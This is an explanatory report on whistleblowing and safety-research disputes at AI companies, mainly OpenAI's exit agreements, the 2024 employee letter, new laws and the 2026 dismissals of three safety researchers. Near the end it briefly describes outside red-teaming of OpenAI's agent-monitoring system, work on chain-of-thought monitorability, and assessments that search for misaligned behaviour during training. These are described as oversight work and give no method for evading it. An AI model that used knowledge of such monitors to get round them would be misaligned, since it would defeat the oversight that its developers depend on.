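OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

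The next day Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

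The signatures make these statements hard to accept as they stand. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule, as had Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents, dated April 10, 2023, which contained the clawback clauses. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his signature contradicted what he had said.

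Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, because he may have signed a long legal document without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, swore in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By Kwon's own account, though, people at OpenAI knew about the provision for weeks before Piper's article, and the company announced a change only after the article appeared.

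OpenAI had written authority to take back departing employees' equity, though it says it never did. The threat was enough to get most of them to sign the exit agreements.

On May 22 OpenAI said that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. This went well beyond Altman's apology, but OpenAI made no commitment on tender offers. It said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from that month, noted that few of the hundreds of people affected had publicly confirmed their release.

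The exit documents are direct evidence that OpenAI restrained criticism, but only indirect evidence that it restrained research. They did not forbid former employees to study AI risk at a university or a nonprofit, and neither of Piper's articles identifies a study that the non-disparagement clause stopped. But a researcher who left and then found a serious flaw in OpenAI's safeguards could hardly publish it without disparaging the company. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could take the scarcity of complaints from former staff as a sign that there was little to complain about.

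### The SEC complaint and Anthropic's agreements

Some whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their letter of July 1, 2024, which followed a formal complaint. According to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing, and they asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement.

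The SEC was a sensible place to complain because one of its rules prohibits imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement silences no one. OpenAI's defence that it had never taken away anyone's equity would therefore be little help. Senator Grassley (2024), who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on August 1. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had let them. The complaint remains an allegation, and the exit papers are better evidence.

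Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 a user of the online forum LessWrong, citing private information, wrote that the company had asked at least some employees to sign agreements they could not mention. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in posts collected as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

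McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. But Neel Nanda, a former employee, said his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss it, and that Anthropic had since released him from all of it. McCandlish then wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

This evidence is good because a signer and the company broadly agree on what happened. The pressure to sign was much weaker than at OpenAI, because someone who turns down a severance deal usually gives up a few weeks' or months' extra pay, while people leaving OpenAI stood to lose what they had already earned. In both cases, outsiders could not tell who had promised to keep quiet. Anthropic publicly explained its practice only after someone else had raised it.

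### The letter of June 2024

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first article, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

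They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with those bodies or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
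4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public.

The signatories argued that they needed special protection because ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks involve no lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example in which a company's internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal. If the company fired an employee for privately reporting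 it to a government agency, she might well have had no legal remedy, because the main California statute protecting her covered only reports of lawbreaking.

A week before the letter, OpenAI responded to complaints about its safety practices by announcing a new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that the committee included many of the company's current board members. Such a committee can receive concerns, but it is not the independent organisation that the signers wanted. When OpenAI later introduced its whistleblowing policy, it said that it considers "rigorous debate about AI" essential.

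Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter disclosed no specific danger. The letter lists general risks, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but describes no failed test or ignored warning. The signers could reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, which was their complaint. But someone with nothing alarming to report could have written the same letter, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding a particular hazard. In July, employees made more specific claims, telling the Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, as Grassley recounted to Altman.

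### What has changed since

California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering developers of the most advanced models, protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for doing so. *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, sets a high threshold, defining catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

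According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents get this protection. An engineer in another department who came across the problem might not qualify. In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a disappointed advocate told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. The cyberattacks Bullock and Arnold imagined would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's threshold unless they also hurt many people.

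The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover that case more easily. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of victims. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. But the bill had not moved since it was introduced and referred to a committee on the same day, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, last updated in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

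A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It could weaken state rules while adding federal ones, depending on the final wording. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve all three proposals.

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, according to Longterm Wiki. The protection still covers only reports of lawbreaking, but the Act regulates serious risks from general-purpose models, so more of the dangers that worried the signers may now count as breaches.

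The companies acted on the letter's first request, which concerned contracts and equity, before legislators did. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave up their standard non-disparagement terms, but could bring them back for criticism that SB 53 does not cover, such as criticism in a newspaper article. The federal bill would make any waiver of the rights it creates unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late, because an employee who doesn't know that a contract is unenforceable will still obey it. They would rather ban companies from writing such contracts, as the SEC's rule does. They also note that the federal proposals leave unclear whether clawing back equity counts as retaliation, even though that was the threat Kokotajlo faced.

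The request for an anonymous channel has led to more written policies. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, the highest score among seven companies, compared with 8.35 for the international standard for such policies. Anthropic and Meta got 2.44 and Google DeepMind 1.54, though assessors could see less of the policies that companies kept private. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against any complaint.

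Anthropic then strengthened its policy, and OpenAI followed in January 2026 with a revised version that has a separate category for AI safety concerns. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls the new version the most comprehensive among the leading companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticisms of the old one. Another company, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign asking companies to publish their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

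SB 53 requires part of what the signers asked for. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, with monthly updates on the company's response. Officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Concerns therefore reach the board, but the law does not give employees the independent expert body that the signers also requested.

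American law has done least for the signers' other two requests, which were for open criticism and for protection when someone publishes confidential information as a last resort. SB 53's list of permitted recipients leaves out journalists and outside researchers, and Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. One reason for such limits is that a broad right to publish could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. But the limits also leave staff who take a concern to an outside evaluator dependent on the company's goodwill, and in 2026 OpenAI dismissed employees who had worked with one.

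## OpenAI's safety researchers: departures in 2024 and dismissals in 2026

Those dismissals followed more than two years in which OpenAI repeatedly lost safety researchers and reorganized their teams. The resources OpenAI gave its safety teams are better evidence of whether it limited their research than the number of people who left, which was the main focus of press coverage. The best-known dispute over resources concerns a promise of computing power.

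### The Superalignment team and its 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Developers at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, which stops working once a model is much more capable than the people judging it. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to align systems far more intelligent than humans. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, test it thoroughly, and then use many copies of it to do the remaining research.

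This would take a lot of chips. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over the four years.

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the company had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, the promised 20 units would be 2 percent of the later total. OpenAI did not say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how much computing power the team would get each year. It also wrote that it expected many other teams to contribute, so people could disagree about whose computing power counted toward the 20 percent.

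Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other in mid-May 2024. Sutskever made no complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November before changing his mind, so he may have left for reasons unrelated to research budgets. A few days later, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

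Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power. Its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20 percent. The sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

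In its public replies, OpenAI did not say how much of the promised computing resources the team had received. Altman answered Leike's posts by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the promise, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original announcement was about one research problem, so most readers would have understood it as a narrower promise. "Safety efforts" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell the product.

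The resignations by themselves are weak evidence that OpenAI limited research. People leave for better offers or after falling out with someone, and both men soon had other work, Leike at Anthropic and Sutskever at a company he founded. Refusing a request for chips limits research more directly, because the experiment may never run. Whether OpenAI broke a promise of computing power can also be checked, at least in principle, because the company knows who used its computers.

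Outsiders have not seen those records, but anonymous sources and a named manager provide fairly good evidence that the team was short of computing power. The manager complained of the shortage before Fortune's story appeared, at a time when departing staff who criticised OpenAI risked losing their equity. It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise as written. The team lasted about ten of its 48 months, and on an even schedule it would have received only about 4 percent of the 2023 total by then. The claim that it "never came close to 20 percent" is therefore less damning than it sounds, though the refused requests are harder to excuse.

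### Aschenbrenner and the reorganisations

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The Information reported that the company accused him of leaking.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He sent it to board members after a serious security incident, and HR gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security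 memo.

OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. He took his concerns to the board and, by his own account, shared a document with outsiders. The two sides disagree about which of these led to his dismissal, and neither has published a document that would settle it.

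OpenAI also kept reorganising its safety teams. In July 2026, nearly two years after breaking up Brundage's team, it merged its safety organisation back into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). On August 18 it added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and conceded that it should have asked for comment first. The leaders responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

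The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Whether the Preparedness team still existed after that depends partly on what counts as a team.

Splitting up a central risk team might even help. The Next Web points out that such a team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may get more done. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical, so it was still testing for risks. No one has identified a study that stopped because of the reorganisation. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring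 safety in favour of shiny products, but he had left two years earlier and no longer had first-hand knowledge.

### Three dismissals and a letter

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted an explanation on X.

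- Tomek Korbak studied how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, a property that researchers call monitorability. He was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or when, and nobody put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
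- Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on tests of models' alignment and took part in the same investigation. He was also trying to get AI companies to agree on limits to models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
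- Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

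Their letter makes three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep Altman's September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors may see.
2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it for as long as safety depends on it.
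3. It should keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that it had parted ways with the three researchers after "a thorough investigation", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

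OpenAI also said it agreed with all three recommendations. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" endorsed them and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### Rule-breaking or pretext

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the company should be able to cite a rule that was in force at the time and specific occasions when each person broke it. It should also have treated other employees the same way for the same conduct, including those who never raised a safety concern. If the rules were a pretext, likely signs would be vague or changing reasons, tolerance of the same conduct in employees who had caused less trouble, and less access for METR afterwards.

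Another possible explanation is that OpenAI began strictly enforcing rules it had previously applied loosely. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind the company's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Managers would have had good reason to look for the source, and anyone checking who talked to outsiders would first have found the people whose jobs required it. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article damaged their work. Their letter also gives this explanation some support. In it, they describe internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time" and complain that conduct that was normal a month earlier might now get someone fired.

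Wang's case fits the pretext theory least well. The reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with METR or Apollo, and she admits opening the email. Her views on pacing were also not unusual at OpenAI, where 394 employees had signed the July letter on the subject. But if her account is complete, dismissal was a harsh response to an accident she reported herself. OpenAI says there was more to her dismissal, and to the others, but hasn't said what.

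The reasons Korbak and Balesni report for their dismissals concern contact with outsiders, which was part of their work. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling extended beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some of it involved that work. Korbak's account of what he heard is therefore probably right, though incomplete.

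OpenAI may still have had grounds to object. Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, much as Aschenbrenner says he had done in 2024. A researcher who decides for himself what is sensitive can easily break a rule that requires someone else's approval. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives. If so, it is hard to see why OpenAI dismissed him without first telling him to stop.

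OpenAI also had reason to care about what information METR received. METR's *Updates* summarises two security incidents that the nonprofit disclosed on August 31. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. OpenAI has not cited the incidents as a reason for the dismissals.

In its public statements that October, OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken, what information was involved, who had received it, or whether anyone had warned them. Employers often keep such details private for legal reasons, and sometimes to protect the employee. But Balesni had publicly invited the company to write to the three with its specific concerns, so protecting their privacy is a poor reason for not telling them. The three also wrote that colleagues were spreading a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which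 OpenAI had never raised with them.

METR could help settle part of this because it knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment when NPR asked. It may have promised confidentiality or worried about losing access, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

OpenAI may have suddenly begun to strictly enforce rules it had applied loosely. Based on what is public, this explains more than either side's account. It accounts for the missing details and the researchers' surprise, and it doesn't require OpenAI to have invented the violations. But it relies on the researchers' description of how the company used to work. The investigation's findings, the text of the policies and the messages at issue could help show whether it is right.

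The three researchers do not say they reported a specific danger shortly before they lost their jobs, so this is not a standard whistleblower case, and SB 53 would probably not have protected them for talking to METR.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who can't tell what Korbak did wrong has good reason to say less to METR than the rules allow. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, and nobody has measured the effect, but OpenAI could reduce it by explaining what the rules allow. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

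### METR's work at OpenAI since the dismissals

The researchers' most testable fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR off. Three weeks after the news broke, METR published an account of another project inside the company, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). That work ran from July 21 to August 11, well before the dismissals, so its publication doesn't prove that the relationship survived them.

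The terms still show what OpenAI allowed that summer. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's internal code and documentation as well as the monitoring system's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff. The project covered the system as it stood on July 21, not the changes that OpenAI was then making to it.

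The embedded assessments are better evidence that the relationship continued. In a November statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it intended to conduct two of them with METR. In one, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR would get versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and would set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The other assessment would further test the monitoring systems, but the two organisations had only a preliminary agreement on it. OpenAI also chose Apollo, where Balesni used to work. A company that wanted to be rid of outside safety groups would not have made these plans, though OpenAI had not yet carried them out.

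The rules for talking to employees look tighter. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of staff who may speak to the assessors. NPR reported in November that if anyone else approaches them, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This partly meets the request for clear rules in the letter, but it also means employees cannot take a concern to Apollo without the company knowing. The rules may not have changed, since Rein and Kaufman do not say in their account of the summer project how they chose the people they interviewed, or whether other staff could approach them privately.
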